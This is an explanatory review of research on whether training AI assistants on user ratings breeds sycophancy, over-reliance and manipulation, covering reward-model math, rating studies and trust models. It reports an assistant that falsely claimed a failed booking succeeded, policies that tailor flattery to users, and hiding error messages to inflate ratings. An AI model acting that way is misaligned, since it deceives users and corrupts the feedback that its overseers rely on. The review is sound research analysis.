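# Whether Optimising User-Rated Satisfaction Induces Over-Reliance and Manipulation in AI Assistants

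## What it means to train an assistant on user ratings

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI let people rate a reply, usually with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. Developers can train on these ratings so that later versions produce more of what people rated well. But people can rate a reply highly even when it doesn't lead to a good outcome. Training on ratings might make an assistant more useful, but it might also make it better at winning trust it does not deserve and, in the worst case, at manipulating the people who rate it.

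Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a rail pass covers the airport train, and the evidence available to the model makes "yes" only about 60% likely. The assistant can reply "probably, but check with the operator" or "yes, it does". The user rates the answer straight away but doesn't find out whether the pass works until the next morning at the ticket barrier, when the rating is already in the training data.

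Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of raters give a confident reply a thumbs up and 60% give one to a hedged reply. The confident reply then rates higher whether the answer has a 60% or a 20% chance of being right, because raters can't tell the two cases apart. Suppose instead that users rate the reply after they learn whether the answer was right, and that 90% approve of a confident reply that was right, 10% approve of one that was wrong, and 60% still approve of the hedge. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the confident reply's expected approval is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%, slightly less than the hedge's. Confidence rates higher only when that chance exceeds 62.5%, so these later ratings reward a tone that follows the evidence.

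*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a training experiment that includes a very similar case. A booking tool fails, but the simulated user (a language model playing the customer) cannot see the failure and rates the assistant's false report of success before the error is discovered.

### From a rating to a changed model

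Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe training an assistant at Meta on feedback from real users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and pick a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The team put together a million examples and raised the share of hearted replies to 10%. Each example contains up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. A reply without a heart therefore counts as a negative example, whether the user was contented or annoyed.

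The next component is the reward model, a smaller language model that the team trained to estimate the probability that a reply will receive a heart. Training the assistant generates far more candidate replies than people could rate, so the reward model's estimates replace the missing ratings. Until the next release, the assistant is trained against these predictions of what users would tap.

The last stage updates the policy, the rule by which the assistant chooses what to reply. Han and colleagues drew four candidate replies to each prompt, selected among them by score and shifted the policy towards the selected one, over roughly 10,000 steps. They trained on predicted hearts alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and they penalised drift away from the starting model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,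 the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, give the core of such an objective in a form that many later systems share:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the conversation so far, y the reply, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training, π₀ the policy it started from, and β the weight of the penalty for drifting from π₀. No term in the formula represents whether y is true or what happens to the user afterwards, so the truth of y matters only as far as it changes r.

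Some methods don't need a separate reward model. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains directly on single replies marked good or bad. This suits user ratings because users seldom see two answers to the same question side by side. With any of these methods, the developer can release the new policy, gather ratings of its conversations, and train again.

### Users and annotators

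Before developers turned to user ratings, they relied mostly on annotators, people paid to judge replies, whom they still use. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, gave them detailed instructions and had them rank four to nine replies to each prompt. They trained a reward model on these rankings so that the score of one reply minus the score of another gives the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first.

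There is a decent case for asking users rather than annotators to rate responses. Annotators have to guess what the user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they may guess wrong. Han and colleagues add that annotation guidelines encode the researchers' preferences, which the public may not share. User ratings also cost the developer nothing and could make the product more personal.

Annotators' ratings can also be gamed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest one possible reason is that authoritative wording fools annotators into approving. If this conjecture is right, professional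 annotators are open to the same problem as the user in the rail-pass example.

When users rate their own conversations, the rater is also the person who wrote the messages. An annotator usually judges an exchange between other parties, so the text contains little information about the annotator. A user's messages contain information about their opinions, their mood and how readily they defer, and Meta's reward model takes up to ten turns of the conversation as input. A policy can therefore learn to give one answer to people who reward flattery and another to people who punish it, without any developer planning it. Williams and colleagues observed such targeting in their simulations.

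### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for describing users' responses, trust and reliance, come from research on autopilots and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could suffer a loss. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the machine provides. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that someone may also distrust a system but have to depend on it.

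Calibrated reliance means acting on the output when it is right and not when it is wrong. There are two ways to miss:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Calibrated reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Calibrated reliance |

Many questions people bring to assistants, such as whether to leave a job, have no known correct answer to check against. On such questions, over-reliance means leaving more of the judgement to the assistant than its reliability justifies.

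The table applies case by case, which makes it stricter than it looks. If an assistant gets 90 answers in 100 right and the user accepts all 100, the user is right 90% of the time, which may beat working alone. Raees and Papangelis would still not call this appropriate, because the user is complying without telling good advice from bad. Lee and See's related notion of resolution describes how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Chatbot users have to get much of their resolution from cues in the reply, and tone is one of the few cues present in every reply. If training makes all replies sound equally confident, even a careful user loses that cue for calibrating trust.

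In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received the correct answers as feedback adjusted their reliance to match how reliable the advice was. When feedback on performance is scarce, people fall back on rules of thumb that lead to both over- and under-reliance, according to work by Lu and Yin reviewed in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). The rail-pass user gets feedback a day late, and someone who asked for advice on a family quarrel may never get any.

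### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed definition, for people or for machines. Carroll and colleagues went through the existing proposals and found four criteria in them.

- Incentive: changing the person's beliefs, feelings or behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the behaviour belongs to a systematic pattern that serves an objective, as opposed to happening by chance. This concerns how the system selects its actions, and implies nothing about a mind.
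- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- Harm: on one proposal, the person would have been better off overall had the system not acted as it did.

Carroll and colleagues offer these as dimensions for a definition to draw on and do not claim that all four must hold. Each has its difficulties. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad. Covertness is a good sign of manipulation, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) equates AI manipulation with covert steering towards a hidden objective. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that guilt trips manipulate people openly. Defining manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or misleading a person's judgement avoids this objection.

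In the rail pass example, the incentive criterion is met if users rate confident replies higher. The influence is covert because the user takes certainty as a sign of good evidence, when it may reflect what earlier users liked. The harm criterion is met if the pass turns out not to be valid. Intent is harder to establish, because it would require showing that the confident tone varies with what the rater will reward and is not just a habit the model copied from confident human writing.

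In honest persuasion, the person knows about the attempt to influence them and can weigh the reasons. Influence can be dishonest even when every statement is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling a traveller about real plane crashes to keep them off a flight. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, make the same point about disclosure. A fitness assistant tells a selective truth if it presents itself as optimising for the user's health but also optimises for time spent in the app.

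Sycophancy is defined by the content of a reply, which agrees with, flatters or validates users beyond what the facts support. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) finds it hard to distinguish from ordinary personalisation, and none of the measurement methods it reviews involves asking people whether they perceive the replies as sycophantic. A sycophantic reply need not be manipulative if the user recognises the flattery. Manipulation can also take the form of disagreement. In the booking experiment, the trained assistant sometimes covered up the tool's failure by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Sycophancy and manipulation both belong to the broader category of feedback gaming, which means obtaining good ratings without deserving them.

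Over-reliance can also arise without manipulation. Lee and See recount how pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over before it crashed their Airbus A320, and how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Neither system was trained on user approval. So if users over-rely on an assistant trained on ratings, the ratings are only one possible cause, and attributing the over-reliance to them requires a comparison with an assistant trained some other way.

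### Four claims

Four more terms come from the theory of sequential choice. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including the conversation so far and the user's knowledge, mood and trust. The policy turns what the assistant can observe of the state into a reply. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, here a user's rating or a prediction of it. The horizon is how far into the future rewards count.

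A system cannot observe users' trust, so formal models treat it as a hidden state to be inferred from behaviour. Chat records provide little evidence for this inference. They show what users type next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they mostly omit private beliefs and later decisions.

The effect of training on user ratings depends heavily on the horizon, which is how far ahead rewards are counted. In InstructGPT's training, each episode consisted of one prompt, one reply and one reward, so a reply that built trust and raised ratings a month later received no extra reward for that increase. Carroll and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot addict anyone in a single step but might over many. They also caution that developers who retrain and tune recommenders, then keep whichever version does best commercially, may select for long-run influence even when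 each training run optimises only one step ahead. The same caution probably applies to assistants.

Whether training on ratings induces over-reliance and manipulation then comes down to four claims.

1. Ratings depart from benefit. Some replies please users and leave them worse off, in a pattern regular enough for training to pick up. Random noise in the ratings would only slow learning down.
2. Trust raises future ratings. A user who trusts the assistant more today rates a reply of the same quality higher tomorrow. This could fail, or even reverse, if trust raises expectations and makes each discovered error more of a letdown.
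3. The best policy under such a reward exploits this. Here the question is mathematical, and the answer turns on the horizon, on how often users discover errors and on how hard trust falls when they do. If one exposed mistake loses the user for good, candour may be the highest-scoring policy.
4. Real training finds that policy. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour: Carroll and colleagues list limited data, too little training, low capacity and convergence on a merely local optimum as reasons why a system may never act on one. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known hint that deployed systems sometimes do.

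Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. If ratings depart from benefit and training exploits the gap, but trust has no effect on later ratings, the assistant would flatter and overstate in individual replies without tending to cultivate dependence. This would still be harmful, but a developer could fix much of it by collecting ratings later, once users know how things turned out. All four claims must hold to produce an assistant that builds unearned trust because that trust raises later ratings. Late ratings might not fix this problem, since a user who has come to trust the assistant may also judge the outcome more kindly.

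## How ratings differ from benefit, and how training amplifies the difference

The first of the four claims holds only if users regularly approve of replies that serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in the records of Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked.

### Which conversations users approve of

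Sharma and colleagues call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't fit their values, or act against those values. In what they call reality distortion, the assistant confirms a doubtful belief, such as that the user's colleagues are spying on them. In value judgement distortion, the user lets the assistant make moral judgements for them, for instance by asking whether a partner is "toxic" and treating the answer as settled. In action distortion, the user lets the assistant make a personal decision, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the assistant wrote it.

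Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate", and the comparison with ratings depends on the boundary between those two grades.

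Severe cases are rare. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) showed severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate and severe cases of any kind made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where users have the least chance of checking an answer, and less than 1% of those about software.

To study ratings, the team used a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs up among flagged conversations, meaning those with moderate or severe potential, with the share among all rated conversations. They made the same comparison for conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user reporting that they had sent the message and regretted it.

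| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up share where there was potential | Thumbs-up share where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgement | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The right-hand column makes sense if ratings respond to what users notice. People who sent a message that wasn't really theirs sometimes realised this quickly and wrote things like "it wasn't me". People who adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it and kept approving of the assistant that had confirmed it.

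But the low ratings after bad actions are partly built into the method. The classifier identifies a bad action largely by the user's regret, and someone who has just typed that they regret following the advice is unlikely to press thumbs up. Users who acted on the advice and were content aren't counted in that category. So the drop doesn't show how people in general rate advice once they have acted on it.

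The high ratings in the middle column may partly reflect who gave them. People who come for reassurance may rate more generously than people who come to fix a bug. Sharma and colleagues had one rating for each whole conversation and could not tell how the same user would have rated a more careful assistant. The pattern held within each topic, which reduces this concern, but people who discuss the same topic can still differ. A conversation with potential for harm may also cause none, and some users who want a ready-made message may be better off with one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. Separating the effect of the reply from differences between the people who ask for it requires an experiment. They cite one by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic assistants left people less willing to repair a quarrel.

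These users seem to have approved mostly of the assistant agreeing with them. In a sample of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user then made a larger claim based on it.

Flagged conversations also became more common in the rated data over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, though new models came out at about that time and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains on the ratings gets a growing share of them from conversations where approval is a poor guide to benefit.

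### Rating the same answer twice

A more direct way to find the gap is to ask the same person about the same answer again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a browser extension. After participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework, the extension prompted them for ratings on five-point scales. If they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed them the old exchange and prompted them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

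Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

| What participants rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
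| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Views became less favourable in every row, but only the fall in trust reached the usual threshold for significance, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing five dimensions. The p-values seem high given the counts, because 29 falls in clarity and no rises would be overwhelming evidence if the conversations were independent. The test probably compared participants rather than conversations, which is correct for repeated ratings but leaves very little statistical power with eight people.

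The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and passed the answer on to colleagues with complete confidence, but a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed YouTube for the confusing parts and found the meal disappointing, although that conversation wasn't rated. In the other direction, a participant raised their rating of an answer's relevance and accuracy after reading several papers for a school project.

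An email about hotels doesn't show that the participant booked one on the assistant's advice, so some second ratings may reflect only the passage of time and a second look at the answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no comparison group that re-rated answers without a related email. Being asked to reconsider can itself make people more critical, and one participant said the repeated surveys had made them warier of the assistant's affirming tone.

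This finding also does not establish the claim about training, because training responds to differences between replies to the same message. If every answer lost 0.4 points after two days, the ranking would stay the same, and training on late ratings would produce the same assistant as training on early ones. To show that early ratings mislead training, a study would have to find that agreeable or overconfident answers lose more points than candid ones, and this study did not compare them.

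### What the rater cannot see

Waiting doesn't help if the rater never finds out what went wrong. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the simulated user couldn't see the tool's error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses such cases as partial observability. The rater sees only part of what the assistant did, infers the rest, and rates the work they believe it did. Training then increases the value the rater believes the work has, which can differ from its actual value.

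They describe two ways this can go wrong. In one, which they call deceptive inflation, the assistant makes its work look better than it is. For example, an assistant might install a program by running a script that works 80% of the time. If the script shows error messages when it fails, the user knows the result each time and approves of 80% of the installations. If the script suppresses the messages, the user sees a clean screen every time. If the user takes a clean screen to mean a 95% chance of success and rates accordingly, the expected rating rises by 15 percentage points, even though the installation works no more often.

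The other failure Lang and colleagues describe is overjustification, in which the assistant spends resources on making an impression. Suppose a silent installation works 90% of the time, but the user, who has no evidence, guesses 70%. A second version works equally often and prints a page of checks. The page raises the user's guess to 90%, but reading it takes time worth 5 points. The silent version is therefore worth 90 points and the wordy one 85, but the user rates them at 70 and 85, so training on these ratings produces the wordy version.

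Lang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best policy. A policy's believed value is its true value, plus whatever the rater overestimates, minus whatever the rater underestimates. The best-looking policy has a believed value at least as high as that of the truly best policy but a lower true value, so its overestimates minus its underestimates must be larger. Compared with the truly best policy, the rater must therefore overestimate it more, which is inflation, or underestimate it less at the expense of true value, which is overjustification, or both.

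The effect on ratings depends heavily on what the rater believes. A user who knows that the script suppresses errors would go back to an 80% guess, so the suppression would not raise the rating. Some displays of effort are also worthwhile because they let the user check the work. Training on delayed ratings, often proposed as a remedy for hasty approval, helps with hidden failures only if the user discovers them before rating.

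### How a small preference grows

So far, the gap between ratings and benefit looks modest. Somewhat more people press thumbs up, or ratings drop by a fraction of a point. Optimisation can turn a modest gap into a large change in behaviour, and the formula from InstructGPT's training shows how. For a given message x, training looks for the policy π with the highest average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

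where r is the reward, π₀ the starting policy and β the weight of the penalty for drifting from it. Since r equals β · log(exp(r/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the expression becomes

−β · log( π(y | x) / ( π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) )

The product in the denominator is positive for every reply the starting policy could give, but it doesn't add up to 1 over all replies. Call its sum Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

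π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The average that training maximises is then β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the average is highest when π equals π*. At this optimum, training has multiplied each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescaled the results to sum to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so differences in reward change the probabilities more.

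Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to study what happens when a user holds a false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for this kind of training.) Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Subtracting the starting policy's rate of agreement from that of π* gives

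change in agreement = Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z(x)

The covariance, taken over the starting policy's replies, is positive if agreeing replies have a larger exp(r/β) on average than correcting ones. A second result is that, as 1/β increases, agreement changes at a rate equal to Cov(A, r) under the policy at the current β. Agreement therefore rises if that policy's agreeing replies score higher on average than its correcting ones, and falls if they score lower.

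If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so its reward on InstructGPT's log-odds scale is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If we assume for simplicity that all agreeable answers get one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(ln 1.5/β), which is 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| Penalty weight β | Agreement, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
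|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 37% |

If the policy is equally likely to endorse the false belief or correct it before training, then with β = 1 it ends up endorsing the belief as often as raters preferred agreement. With β = 0.1, it endorses the belief about 98% of the time, although 40% of the judgements favoured the correction. At this lower β, a model that almost never endorsed the belief before training does so more than a third of the time afterwards.

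The numbers depend on the scale of the reward. A reward model that predicts hearts or thumbs up returns probabilities, so the gaps between its scores are smaller. In the rail-pass example, the confident reply scored 0.1 higher than the hedged one. If the model started out giving each reply half the time, β = 0.1 would make 73% of its replies confident, and β = 0.02 would make more than 99% confident. A developer who tunes β until the model's ratings clearly improve may well choose a value that low.

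A developer can also select replies with the reward model without this formula. In best-of-N sampling, the model drafts N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If every agreeable draft scores above every correction, as in the simplified example, a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 5. If the model then writes four drafts, the number Han and colleagues used at Meta, and each is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, the selected reply agrees 94% of the time, because all four drafts are corrections only 1 time in 16. In practice, the scores of agreeable drafts and corrections overlap, which weakens the effect.

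The derivation covers one message and one reply and does not depend on trust, so it would hold even for users who never came back.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. To measure the raters' bias, they compare pairs of replies, each with one agreeing and one correcting reply. They convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply in each pair into log-odds, then average over the pairs. If the raters' preferences fit the reward model's assumptions, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting replies. If the preferences fit only roughly, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large enough relative to the reward model's errors.

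Raters might favour agreement because it sounds kinder and spares the user embarrassment, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake, so the correction looks wrong to them. Shared mistakes matter more when the rater is the user. An annotator may or may not believe that muscle turns into fat when you stop exercising (an example from the paper's prompts), but a user who has just said so probably does. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts yields more sycophantic models than training on independent annotators' ratings. They did not test this, and it is probably the most important open question in their paper for assistants trained on users' thumbs and heart ratings. The conjecture leaves out that users sometimes know facts about their own situation, unknown to annotators, that make the correction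 wrong.

The derivation assumes that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that the final policy reaches the exact optimum. Actual training uses finite data, stops before the optimum, and updates a network that can't adjust the probability of each reply separately. The results therefore indicate which way training pushes, but they don't predict how sycophantic a given product will be.

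### What reward models actually score highly

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models show such a gap. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken hunch, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies written to support the user scored higher on average. The share was similar for reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

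The reward models favoured the correction on the other 60–70% of prompts, so training a model to score well with them should make it more truthful on those prompts. Part of the measured gap may come from style, because the instructions to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive prose, and the researchers did not control for length or tone.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, they split the prompts by its sign and ran best-of-N sampling on replies from a different model. In line with the theory, sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning replies, so this result mainly confirms that its preferences carry over from one model's replies to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.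 That is a more realistic test, though it compares only one pair of models.

By contrast, when replies were selected using Anthropic's own reward model, the share that were disempowering changed little as selection got stronger, so the covariance in the derivation was close to zero. Sharma and colleagues wrote 3,600 synthetic conversations that invited disempowering replies and kept the 360 that elicited them most reliably. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected among them using a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

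Users rated these conversations more favourably, but a reward model built for broader aims did not clearly score them higher. This suggests that the choice of training signal matters, and that a bias in user ratings doesn't automatically carry over to every reward. However, the grader sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and such noise tends to hide an effect. Choosing among 32 drafts also optimises less strongly than a long training run. And a reward model that neither favours nor penalises disempowering replies won't remove those the assistant already gives.

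### When the effect vanishes or reverses

Training doesn't change the rate of agreement if the starting policy never or always agrees with the false belief, because training only reweights replies that the policy could already give. The size of the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. If a model gives a fact very high probability whatever the user thinks, p is close to zero and the model is largely protected. This protection is limited, since a starting rate of 1% in the table above still grew to 37% under a weak penalty.

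The effect also disappears if agreeing and correcting replies have the same average of exp(r/β), and reverses if correcting replies have the higher average. If raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, the same calculation shows that a model that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing less than 2% of the time at β = 0.1. Optimisation amplifies a slight preference for honesty as readily as one for flattery. Developers can also add other rewards. In the worked example, a separate reward for accuracy outweighs the raters' preference if it favours the correction by more than 0.41 on the same scale.

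Shapira and colleagues show that when replies of the same kind differ in score, raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even though agreeing replies have the lower mean reward. Suppose four in five agreeing replies are tactful and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they win only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of all comparisons, but the fawning replies score so badly that its mean reward is 0.09 below that of corrections. A developer who checked only the mean would miss the preference for agreement and conclude that training was safe.

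Starting from 50% agreement, training raises agreement to 60% with β = 1 and to more than 99% with β = 0.1. At β = 1, fawning replies fall from a tenth of all replies to less than half a percent, and tactful ones replace them. If real preferences resemble these, training would remove the flattery that people find embarrassing and keep the flattery they don't notice, so testers who look for the crude kind would see an improvement.

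The reversal can also favour honesty. In a construction from the paper's appendix, agreeing replies all have a reward of 1, while most corrections have 0 and a few have something much higher. If one correction in twenty is so well put that it has a reward of 3, and agreement and correction start out equally likely, then β = 1 raises agreement to 58%, but β = 0.5 lowers it to 26%, and β = 0.2 to under 0.1%. Under strong optimisation (low β), the model gives the rare excellent correction almost every time. Whether more training makes a model more or less sycophantic therefore depends on which kind of reply gets the highest scores, and average scores don't show which kind that is.

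### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose a change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. On messages that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with it. The smallest penalty that works is

λ = max( 0, β · log(m₁/m₀) )

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing replies and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. In the worked example, λ comes out at ln 1.5 for any β, exactly the advantage that the raters gave to agreement. Subtracting it leaves the two kinds of reply level, and the policy stays at 50%.

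The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing replies equally, so it doesn't change the relative odds among those replies or among the corrections. The model can still learn to be clearer or more polite. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting one, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Calculating a separate λ for each message would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all messages with false beliefs, which limits agreement on average across those messages.

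They did not test the correction on a model. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That result supports penalising agreement in general, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

The correction also does not remove sycophancy, since a model that endorsed half of its users' false beliefs before training may still endorse half of them afterwards. It also requires two things that developers may lack. The first is a detector of agreement that stays reliable while the model is trained against it. A reply can support a belief by leaving things out, and training would favour whatever kinds of support the detector misses. The second is knowledge of which beliefs are false. Developers have an answer key for trivia questions but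 not for a user who asks whether their sister was wrong to skip the wedding, and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged came disproportionately from such questions.

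## Models that treat trust as a hidden state

The calculation for single replies assumes the user doesn't remember earlier messages. A model can show whether an assistant benefits from building trust now and using it later only if trust in the model carries over from one interaction to the next. The models that include this come from robotics, where a robot often works with someone who can overrule it.

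### How trust changes and what people do with it

Every such model has two parts. A trust dynamics model describes how trust changes with experience. A trust-behaviour model describes what the person does at each level of trust.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, estimated both parts for a simulated robot that takes objects off grocery shelves. The robot can try to pick up an object itself or ask the human supervisor to steer its arm. When it tries, the supervisor can let it go ahead or take over. Obstacles make some objects harder to reach. In the model, trust is either high or low. The estimates come from 33 people who each did 71 trials.

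In the fitted model, a supervisor with high trust lets the robot attempt a hard object 94% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervisor with low trust. For easy objects the figures are 100% and 97%, so trust hardly affects behaviour when little can go wrong. The outcome of an attempt then changes trust:

| What the supervisor saw | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
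|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy object | 100% | 0% |
| Failure on an easy object | 29% | 0% |
| Success on a hard object | 100% | 64% |
| Failure on a hard object | 67% | 12% |

Failing at an easy task damages trust the most, and only success at a hard task does much to repair it. The estimates in the right-hand column are uncertain because supervisors seldom had low trust. For example, the 64% figure has an uncertainty of 27 percentage points.

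The robot can't observe trust, so it tracks a belief, the probability that trust is high. In the fitted model, this starts at 82% each session. The supervisor takes over on a hard object 6% of the time when trust is high and 57% of the time when it is low. After a takeover, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to (0.82 × 0.06) / (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57), or about 32%. If the supervisor lets the robot proceed instead, the belief rises to 91%. The trust dynamics shift the belief again once the outcome is known.

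Adding a reward turns this into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of sequential choice in which part of the state is hidden. Its solution is a policy that picks an action for each belief to maximise the expected total reward over the horizon. Because actions change trust and trust affects later rewards, the best policy may give up some reward now to raise or lower trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses the same structure, with a two-valued trust state that depends on how deliveries turn out and on the robot's message after a failure.

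### A robot that clears a table

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, call their version the trust-POMDP. A robot and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object instead. The team's reward depends on the object and on what happens:

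| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't. To model how trust changes, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people online. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to intervene, and filled in a trust questionnaire after each step. In the fitted model, new trust is a linear function of old trust plus noise, with separate coefficients for each outcome. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures with worse consequences lowered it more.

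The behaviour model turns trust θ into the person's estimate b that the robot will succeed with a given object, and then turns b into the probability of letting it try:

b = S(γθ + η)

P(let it try) = S(b · reward for success + (1 − b) · reward for failure)

S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ and η are fitted for each object. Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of success lets it try the glass only 5% of the time but lets it try a bottle 62% of the time. Someone who thinks it has a 90% chance lets it try the glass 86% of the time. Trust therefore matters most where a failure would do more damage. This model fitted people's choices better than one without trust (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), but the gain is small for a model with at least three extra parameters.

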